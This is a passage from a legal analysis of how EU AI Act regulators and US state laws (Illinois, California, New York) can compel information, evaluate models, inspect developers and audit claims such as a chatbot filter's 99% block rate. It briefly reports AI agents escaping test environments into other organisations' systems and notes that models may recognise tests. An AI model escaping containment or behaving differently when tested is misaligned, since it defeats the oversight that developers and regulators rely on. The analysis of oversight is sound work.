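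Each decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. These matter because the 2,995 requests needed to support a claim of 99.9% would take more than 12 days through an interface that accepted ten requests an hour. The developer must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

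The access must also be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. To measure the average block rate, testers need the live service and perhaps a version without the filter. The Commission would find it harder to justify demanding the weights for that purpose alone, but could do so if testers wanted to use the model's gradients to search for the worst wordings. A developer might object that a filter is separate software, not part of "the general-purpose AI model" that Article 92 covers. The references to hosting infrastructure and system state weaken that objection, though no court has yet decided the point.

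The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could record what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With logging on, the developer's staff could read the test requests as they arrived and block those wordings without fixing the underlying weakness. They could also train a later model on the tests. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to promise not to do these things, but the Commission can deny developers the records they would need to do them.

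Disabling the logs would leave the developer with less evidence if a tester copied the weights. It also wouldn't stop the model from recognising a test from the requests themselves.

### Choosing the experts

The AI Office can run an evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. To find them, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to publish a call for expressions of interest, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules. The Commission may also use a call to build a standing list, from which it can later choose experts without a new procedure. In an urgent case, the panel or an existing list would presumably be fastest.

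When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contracts with the developer under examination or any other developer over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the field's few hundred specialists, because they have tested models for the companies that make them. Without a ban, the strength of the safeguard will depend on how much weight the Commission gives recent contracts in each case.

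Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and keep what they learn confidential. The Commission must also assess their security arrangements before appointing them, because a careless expert could leak valuable model weights.

A developer that believes an expert fails to meet the criteria may submit "reasoned observations", but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the failure. It may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances have changed so much that their independence is in serious doubt, or one who fails to protect confidential information. The clause on dismissal mistakenly refers to observations under paragraph 4, when the right to make them is in paragraph 5. This error should do little harm because the meaning is clear enough.

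### Corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer take measures to comply with its basic duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office therefore has to evaluate a model before it can use this clause to make the developer, for example, strengthen its filter against cyberattacks.

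Oddly, Article 93 attaches no such condition to the more drastic step of withdrawing a model, which need only be necessary and appropriate. Even so, the Commission would probably struggle to defend a withdrawal in court without technical evidence.

If a developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make that commitment binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. A settlement may get a filter repaired sooner than litigation would, but the public might never learn whether the original 99% claim was true.

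The implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin and without completing an evaluation. The Commission must find, on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has infringed the Act. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

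The maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. According to the commentary on Mondaq, the same maximum applies to developers that ignore a request for information, answer it misleadingly or obstruct an evaluation. Refusing access to hide an infringement therefore doesn't lower the maximum fine.

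Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages blacked out. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom the developer has named in advance can read the rest of the file unredacted, under terms that forbid them to share it with the developer. This lets them test the Commission's case while protecting sources such as a customer who supplied confidential records. In exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, and neither they nor the developer can see its internal correspondence.

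### The 99% claim under the procedure

Suppose the developer publishes its claim in March 2027, and the engineer reports the dropped requests through the AI Office's tool in April. The Commission uses Article 91 to request every test request, every answer and the grading rule, and chooses a four-week deadline. The developer can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

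In May the developer sends all 2,400 requests, and officials calculate that the filter blocked 96.8% of them. Nobody has tested how the current version handles other languages, so the information is insufficient and the AI Office can begin an evaluation after consulting the Board. In its decision, the Commission requires the developer to give access to the live filter and a copy of the model without it, provide enough capacity for several thousand requests a day, and disable logging. Two members of the scientific panel run the tests and find that the filter fails to block one in five requests in Polish.

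If this raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request a better filter. The developer might offer to retrain the filter and test it in all the EU's official languages, and the Commission could make that promise binding. If officials had been worried about cyberattacks from the start, they could have cited systemic risk and begun with the tests, saving at least the four weeks.

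The developer might instead have sent only the 2,000 favourable requests in May. The Commission can fine a developer for an incomplete answer if the AI Office discovers the omission, which the engineer's report would reveal in this case. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine, so until May 2032. A request for access in September 2027 would restart the five years, as would a further request for information, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings. Restarts cannot extend the period beyond ten years from the conduct, here May 2037, not counting any time during which a court is reviewing the Commission's decision.

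| Stage | Time limit | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an information request | The date in the request | No |
| Giving access to the model | Without undue delay, and by the date in the decision | No |
| Objecting to an expert | None stated | No |
| Completing an evaluation | None stated | No |
| Answering preliminary findings | The date the Commission sets | Only the minimum of 21 days |
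| Objecting when the Commission plans to disclose supposedly confidential information | One week | Yes |
| Imposing a fine | Five years from the conduct, with restarts, up to ten | Yes |
| Collecting a fine | Five years after the decision becomes final, with restarts | Yes |

The fixed deadlines mostly apply to the end of the process, when the Commission already has its evidence. Before that, the pace depends on the deadlines the Commission sets and how many extensions it grants. This flexibility suits cases of very different sizes, but developers can replace a model within months, and nothing requires the AI Office to finish evaluating a model while it is still in use.

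### The first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, and he is well placed to know because his firm represents developers. The commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported a spokesman's confirmation of the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post on enforcement that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, published on the weekend of 29 August, which is mentioned in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

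Accounts of who received the requests conflict as well. One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other concerned copyright and training data. According to the Mondaq commentary, the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies. But TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as telling reporters that the requests went to more than 30 companies in two main areas. Virkkunen later said, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, that about 10 developers of the most advanced models received questions about security and about 20 companies received questions about copyright. Her figures add up to roughly Regnier's total, so "more than 30" almost certainly covers both sets.

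The safety questions covered developers' protections, their use of external experts to test models, and their monitoring of models already on the market. Virkkunen said that the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out external evaluations. According to the Mondaq commentary, the copyright questions went to companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal dialogues.

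The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and Regnier cited their simplicity as the reason for not naming the recipients. The title could mislead, because for some AI systems, as distinct from models, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company may decline to answer, from requests by formal decision. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction and says the developer "shall supply the information requested". Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report from the German news agency dpa, accordingly describes the requests as binding. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a step before a possible formal investigation.

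In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. By then the Commission was analysing the replies to the August requests.

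Virkkunen told ECO that both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. This seriously limits compelled disclosure, because even an honest developer cannot hand over records of events it has not noticed.

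The Commission does not appear to have announced any evaluation, appointment of experts or fine under these articles by early December 2026. It would not name the companies it questioned in August, so it might also begin an evaluation without announcing it. A slow start would not be unusual. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened formal proceedings against several companies within months but, according to Christoph, imposed no fines in the first year. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission also used that law to send requests to Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December about apps that generate fake nude images, so those requests were not a further use of Article 91.

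### Premises, staff and unreleased models

Articles 90 to 93 contain no power to enter a developer's premises, search its files or question its employees, and the implementing regulation adds none. Access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model might take testers close to the developer's servers, but its purpose is to evaluate the model, and it would be hard to read as a right to search an office. Article 75a does allow the AI Office to conduct interviews and inspections for certain AI systems, so a developer could argue that the legislators deliberately left those powers out of the articles on models.

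The gap matters most when a developer conceals evidence. The AI Office can demand the 400 dropped requests and fine a developer for withholding them, but under these articles it can't search a company laptop for them. It also can't summon the engineer. It can send written questions to the company, which may answer through its lawyers. The reporting tool partly fills the gap if the engineer is willing to come forward.

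Technical staff are also scarce. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the evaluation unit, though the two figures may cover slightly different groups. Forty people would be about four for each of the ten or so developers of the most advanced models. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff but no comparable legal powers. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

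The AI Office can draw on the expertise of the scientific panel and of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist it has appointed as lead scientific adviser on matters including model testing. But advisers don't replace a permanent team that can run several evaluations at once. Virkkunen has acknowledged that the models are becoming harder to assess and that good evaluations require great expertise and enough time.

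Testers also need somewhere to run their tests. Testing a filter requires little more than an interface, but testing an agent requires a sealed environment with simulated networks, accounts and websites. The European Commission has described a call for tenders for technical assistance on AI safety, which includes a separately awarded contract for evaluating the safety and security of agents. The AI Office therefore seems likely to rely on contractors for at least part of this work. It could also test on the developer's infrastructure, but any faults in the developer's environment would then affect the AI Office's tests.

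On a literal reading of the Act, the AI Office cannot evaluate a model that is not yet on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* reproduces, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Yet a developer's internal tests can be dangerous, as the escapes of 2026 showed.

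Some other provisions apply before release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office may hear of a model long before it can test it. Interim measures can prevent a model from being made available, which implies that the Commission has some authority over unreleased models. The November questions about escapes during testing suggest that the Commission believes it can at least demand information about unreleased models, perhaps because both companies also have models on the market whose compliance it can assess. A developer with no released model would have a better argument for refusing. For an unreleased version of the filtered model, the AI Office could probably ask the developer for its test results, but it might have to wait until the launch to check them.

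## The EU AI Act: inspections, source code and testing of AI systems

Officials investigating a general-purpose model have no power to search its developer's offices, but officials investigating a product built on that model sometimes do. The AI Act regulates models and AI systems separately. A model is the trained network, while an AI system is what people use, typically a model plus a user interface, hidden instructions and filters. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions.

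The filter with the 99% claim is part of a chatbot, which is an AI system. The objection that a filter is separate from the model is therefore weak when officials investigate the whole chatbot.

### Which systems the AI Office supervises

National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that checks toys and other products, supervise most AI systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026) amended the Act and reserved two groups of systems for the AI Office in a new Article 75(1). The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model that the same developer, or another company in its corporate group, also developed. The second is systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

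The old Article 75 covered only systems from the same provider as the model, so a developer could have argued that a chatbot released through a subsidiary fell outside it. It also didn't say that the Office's authority was exclusive.

In the first group, national authorities remain responsible for systems related to products under EU product-safety law, systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

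If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool but may know very little about the model. Under Article 75(3), an authority that cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office for help. The Office enforces access to that information and must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. A national authority can also ask the Office to act against a system that the Office supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

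### Requests, orders and undercover tests

Article 75a gives the AI Office the investigative powers of a market surveillance authority. Most of these powers come from a general 2019 regulation (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated version). Article 75a adds conditions to some of them, and the Office may not avoid those conditions by relying on the general regulation.

The Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. A developer may ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. A developer that sent only the 2,000 favourable test requests and presented them as the whole test would risk a fine. Simple requests are still useful because an honest company may answer quickly, and officials can learn from a refusal where a binding decision might be worthwhile.

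A decision obliges the developer to answer, though the developer can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Article 99 caps the fine for a false answer at €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fine for disobeying a decision can reach €15 million or 3%. A developer with damaging records might therefore risk less by lying than by refusing, although the Office could argue that a false answer also disobeys the decision. The Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, which is about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

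The Office can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, without first opening a formal investigation. It needs "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" only if it opens a formal investigation, and it must then notify the company. An early draft would have required the Office to open an investigation whenever it had such grounds. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that the member states made this optional. The change has a limited effect on fact-finding, because the Office can use most of the powers without a formal investigation.

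Once the Office opens an investigation, the company can offer binding commitments, as a model developer also can. The Office must publish any decision accepting them, naming the company and giving the main content. It may reopen the case if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The public would learn that the company had promised to repair the filter, but might not learn the true block rate.

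Market surveillance authorities can also obtain samples of a product under a cover identity, inspect them and reverse-engineer them. The European Commission's *Article 74*, part of an online edition of the amended Act, allows them to do this remotely. Officials could take out an ordinary subscription to the chatbot in another name and try their own requests on it. This gives them only black-box access, but it ensures that they test what customers get, and the developer cannot prepare for the test. The chatbot might still detect from the content of the requests that it is being tested.

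The Office can also order a company to give access to its system and explain how it works, and to keep any data and documents needed to assess compliance. A retention order issued on the first day could preserve the test files and, on a reasonable reading, a copy of the filter as it was that day. It cannot recover results deleted before then.

The general regulation complicates this by giving companies at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, decision or order, unless the matter is urgent. Read literally, that gives a developer at least two weeks' warning of an order not to delete its files. To avoid giving that warning, the Office would have to rely on the urgency exception, which the regulation ties to health, safety or other public interests that the law protects.

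### Entering the premises

Article 75a allows remote and on-site inspections, and the general regulation lets authorities arrive unannounced. Officials may enter business premises, examine and copy any records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms or files during the inspection. They could search a company laptop for the 400 dropped requests and ask the engineer in person why her managers left them out. Agence Europe compares these powers to those in competition law, under which the Commission has long searched the offices of suspected cartels.

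Officials must notify the national authority before an inspection. On arrival, they must explain the inspection's subject and purpose, the possible fines and the company's right to go to the Court of Justice. If someone obstructs them, the national authority must help and may call in the police. If an employee keeps silent or gives incomplete or incorrect answers, the company is liable for the periodic penalties, not the employee.

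National law determines whether a judge must approve the inspection. If approval is required, the Office must apply for it; otherwise, it may still apply as a precaution. The judge must promptly check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge can ask why the Office suspects a breach, how serious the breach would be and how the person facing the search is involved. However, the judge may not review whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Office's file. Only the Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the Office's decision.

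This division protects companies from a disproportionate search but leaves the judge dependent on the Office's own account of the evidence. It also makes suspicion more important than it appears from Article 75a, which lets officials inspect a system without first opening an investigation. Officials who cannot give a judge any grounds for suspicion may not be allowed in. A routine visit might be possible in one member state and impractical in another.

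The Office can also ask a national authority to carry out an inspection for it, under that country's own rules. This could help because the Office's evaluation unit has only a few dozen staff. For technical work, the Office may appoint independent outside experts and auditors, or borrow specialists from willing national authorities. Article 75a requires only that outside experts be independent. It does not include the detailed checks on an expert's recent contracts and shared ownership that the 2026 implementing regulation prescribes for model evaluations.

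The Office can recover from a company the full cost of its work on a breach, including staff and equipment. A developer whose filter fails may have to pay for experts it did not choose. The provision covers only "instances of non-compliance", so the public pays when officials investigate a claim and find it true.

### Developers based outside the Union

AI Office officials may enter only premises in the Union, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters in California. At a European branch, officials might find lawyers and sales staff but not the people who trained the filter. They could also visit the company's authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that acts for a foreign provider, because the Act counts representatives among the "operators" it regulates. A representative is likely to have little beyond the official documentation.

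The limit on entry doesn't apply to demands for information. The general regulation lets authorities require documents and data wherever a company stores them, so a developer cannot refuse to produce a file on the grounds that it is on an American server. It is less clear whether an official in the developer's Dublin office may open that file from an employee's computer. Article 75a lets officials examine data "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored" but doesn't mention where the data are stored. A company could argue that this omission excludes servers abroad. The Office could reply that the official is in Dublin and that the employee opens the same files every day.

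For a developer with no premises in the Union, the Office would have to use remote inspection, undercover tests and binding decisions. If the developer did not comply, the Office could fine it and keep its system off the European market. That threat is serious for a company with many European customers, but it does not give officials a face-to-face interview with an engineer who knows what happened.

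### Source code as a last resort

Some powers in the Act apply only to high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools and certain product safety components. Article 74(12) gives authorities full access to such a system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. With the data alone, authorities could check whether a developer had trained a system on the same data used to test it.

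Article 74(13) sets stricter rules for access to source code. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions, which the July amendments left unchanged. Access must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and tests, audits and checks based on the developer's data and documentation must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". The AI Office can make the request in either of its two forms, so a developer may decline the first.

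The case for this exhaustion rule is that source code is a valuable secret that an authority seldom needs. Officials can find out how often a recruitment tool rejects qualified applicants by running it on sample applications. They would learn less from reading the code, and more people would be in a position to leak it. The rule also forces officials to work out what they are looking for before they request it.

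Requiring these steps first delays access to the source code. If the documents take four weeks, the tests take ten, and the developer then uses its ten working days to comment, officials first see the code after 16 weeks. By then, a company that updates its product monthly may have replaced the version under investigation several times. A retention order would preserve the old code but would not speed up the investigation. The developer can also dispute whether the second condition is met by proposing one more test.

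A more basic problem is that tests can miss some faults. If the code relaxes a check for large customers, or tightens it for accounts that look official, officials may find nothing wrong in any test they run. They would then have no obvious ground for calling the tests insufficient, even though reading the code would have revealed the fault in an afternoon. Because of the word "or", an authority could argue from the start that testing is insufficient for finding hidden conditions, since no test can settle whether they exist. No court appears to have ruled on this reading.

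The necessity condition and the Act's duty of confidentiality already protect developers from unnecessary requests. Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. The exhaustion rule adds some protection where the dispute is about average performance, but mostly adds delay where officials suspect concealment. The rule also leaves open whether "source code" includes a model's weights, which determine the behaviour of many AI systems far more than the code around them. The implementing regulation for models lets the Commission request both source code and weights without exhausting other tests first.

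Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou explain in *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems* (2025) that the general market surveillance regulation applies wherever the AI Act has no specific rule. That regulation allows access to embedded software when it is necessary to assess compliance, without requiring authorities to exhaust other methods first. An authority might therefore claim easier access to the code of a system outside the high-risk class than to the code of a high-risk one. Developers would answer that the legislators meant to allow access to source code only for high-risk systems, which is probably the more natural reading.

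### Tests at the request of a rights authority

Article 77 covers the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as those that deal with discrimination. Since the July amendments, these bodies obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the developer for any it lacks. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has infringed these rights, the body may make a reasoned request for technical testing of a high-risk system. The authority "shall organise the testing" within a reasonable time and closely involve the body that asked, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*.

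Suppose an equality body wants to know whether a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men, and the developer's files give only the tool's overall accuracy. The market surveillance authority could submit 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the tool made no distinction and there were no ties, it would rank the woman lower in about 250 pairs. A count of 290 or more would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

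This trigger is better designed than the exhaustion rule. It requires a gap in the documents but not proof of a breach, and once the body makes a proper request, the market surveillance authority must arrange a test. The body also needs no laboratory of its own. The trigger's weakness is the phrase "reasonable time", which sets no deadline. The clause is also of little use for the 99% claim, because a filter against computer attacks rarely raises a question of fundamental rights.

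### What officials can enforce, and from when

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the AI Office's powers over AI systems. Many of the duties those powers are meant to enforce take effect later.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 |
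| General transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

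The rules on source code and on tests for rights authorities concern high-risk systems, so they can have little practical effect before December 2027. Even then, the requirements will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for use by public authorities. Developers and users of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

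Inspectors can enforce the new ban on intimate images from 2 December 2026, a year before the first high-risk requirements apply. The ban covers systems that are intended to make such images, or that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them without reasonable and adequate safeguards. The amending regulation lists filters among the possible safeguards, which should work "demonstrably". If a developer claimed that its image generator blocked 99% of requests for such images, the AI Office could test the product undercover, demand the records and, with a judge's approval where necessary, search the developer's European offices.

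A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it could help an attacker, so to investigate the chatbot's filter against computer attacks, the Office would normally have to rely on its powers over models, which do not include entry. Article 75a allows officials to use what they collect "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which seems to include the duties on models. If officials found an email about the 400 dropped requests during a genuine inspection of the image generator, it might therefore become evidence in the case about the model. If the inspection were only a pretext for finding that email, the developer would have a strong ground for challenging it.

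## State laws in Illinois, California and New York: private auditors and public powers

European officials cannot enter the American offices where developers build many of the leading models, and Congress has passed no comparable law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how states have begun to regulate the most capable models instead. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027. All three rely mainly on documents that the developer writes. Only Illinois also requires an outside audit, and the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

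### Who has to comply in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in early July 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally capable model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents, but doesn't need an audit.

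From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework describes the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, which safeguards it applies and how it uses outsiders to test them. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format will make it easier to compare successive releases, but the developer still produces the figures itself.

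Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause property losses above $1 billion. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade human control, or commit a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The definition would cover a cyberattack on this scale by an AI agent acting alone, but it may not cover an equally damaging one by a hacker who follows a chatbot's advice, because the hacker is overseeing the attack.

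This matters for the 99% claim because the filter blocks requests for help, and many of those requests come from people who would carry out the attack themselves. The developer could therefore argue that its claim has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. It could make the same argument in California and New York, since Illinois closely follows their definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Suppose, then, that the developer's framework names the filter as one of its safeguards against attacks by agents.

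### What the auditor may see

A large developer must retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards, have demonstrated competence, and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could therefore qualify by working with a small evaluation group, as Brundage and colleagues also suggested. No state body licenses the auditor or approves the developer's choice.

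The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. In the filter example, the auditor could ask for all 2,400 test requests, because nobody can check the 99.2% figure without them. It is less clear that "materials" include the running model, let alone its weights. The developer can also require the auditor to work on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits help protect a list of requests that got past the filter, but an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a finding later.

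If the developer refuses to hand over a file, the Act gives the auditor no power to compel disclosure. The Attorney General could sue, arguing that the developer has not had the audit the law requires, but would first have to learn of the refusal. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed but doesn't have to list what the developer withheld.

The report must also cover:

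- whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improvement;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework;
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and how the auditor manages them.

The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

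### Compliance with a framework and the truth of a claim

The audit tests whether the developer has complied with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. How much the audit reveals about the filter therefore depends on what the developer promised. If the framework states that the filter will block at least 99% of test requests before each release, the auditor can recalculate the rate from the files, find that it is 96.8% and report a material deviation. If the framework states only that staff will test the filter before each release and review the results, the same files show that the developer complied.

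A developer therefore has a reason to write a vague framework. Illinois requires it to describe how it "approaches" each subject. New York's wording is stricter, requiring a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each one, but its law provides no auditor to check that the developer complies.

The Illinois audit covers more than the word "compliance" suggests, because Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages it, and about whether the developer follows its framework. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section has to ask whether the published 99.2% was misleading, even if the framework promised no particular rate. The developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Managers who had heard the engineer's warning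 about the 400 dropped requests would find that hard to show.

But the auditor can do all this without testing the filter, because the Act doesn't require new tests. An audit based on the developer's files could confirm an accurate figure and still miss that the filter lets through one in five requests in Polish. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the auditor might have the documents of AAL-2 without the model access that even AAL-1 includes. A good auditor could ask to run tests and record the developer's answer in the report.

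### The report that state officials may not see

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body, including the agency, has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The Attorney General and the agency may ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions".

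The legislators evidently expected officials to receive unredacted copies sometimes. The Act exempts from public records requests any unredacted report, and any of the auditor's working papers, that the agency or the Attorney General receives. That exemption would protect a copy that a developer volunteered or a court ordered it to produce, but it doesn't require the developer to produce one.

Redactions could seriously limit what officials learn about the filter, because the developer has the most reason to black out the passages explaining how requests get through, and those passages also show how bad the problem is. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret. If officials suspected that the developer had cited cybersecurity to hide something embarrassing, they could sue it for publishing a document that does not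 comply, but they would have to guess what had been redacted. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, so the evidence should at least survive a long dispute.

The Act gives the Attorney General the exclusive right to sue for penalties but no power to demand documents before suing. It leaves remedies under other laws intact, and the most useful of these laws is probably the Illinois Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act. That older statute allows the Attorney General to require written statements under oath, examine records, question witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas to find out whether a business has engaged in deceptive practices. If the developer had used the 99% figure to sell its chatbot, these powers would probably cover the unredacted report and the test files.

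The developer might reply that a statement in a framework it was legally required to publish is not a trade practice. That argument is untested because the safety Act has not taken effect. If the argument succeeded, the Attorney General could still sue under the safety Act and seek the documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant evidence. But a lawsuit needs some factual basis, and the redactions may have hidden it.

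The engineer could supply that basis. The Act forbids retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. These employees can also call the Attorney General's workplace hotline. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A drafting error may expose employees' reports to public records requests, because the clause exempting them refers to Section 30, while the rules on such reports are in Section 20. Other exemptions might still keep the engineer's report private.

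### After an adverse audit

Suppose the auditor reports on 1 June 2028 that the developer dropped the 400 requests and broke its promise of 99%. The developer has until 1 July to publish the redacted report, after which the prescribed procedure ends. The developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations or repeat the test, no official has to open an investigation, and the model can stay on sale. The next audit is due the following year, and the Act sets no deadline for completing it.

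The Attorney General may seek a penalty if a developer fails to follow its own framework, because that is a violation. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the EU AI Act's maximum for model developers. Brundage and colleagues expected an AAL-2 audit to cost at least about $1 million, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it was fined, leaving aside the publicity and any further violations.

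The developer can also easily pass the next audit by lowering the promised rate in its framework from 99% to 95% and publishing the new version with a justification within 30 days. The filter that failed at 96.8% would then comply. The change would not excuse the earlier violation, and readers could see that the company had lowered its standard, but the auditor would have no remaining grounds to object.

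### California: voluntary audits and registered auditors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the model for much of the Illinois Act. According to Cooley, the bill requires large developers to publish a framework and risk summaries, send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from their internal use of models, and keep an anonymous reporting channel for employees. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and the responsible agency has no general power to make further rules.

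California's SB 53 does not require audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's AI policy working group had recommended third-party audits. In September 2026, California enacted two more laws, both on auditing, but neither requires developers to be audited.

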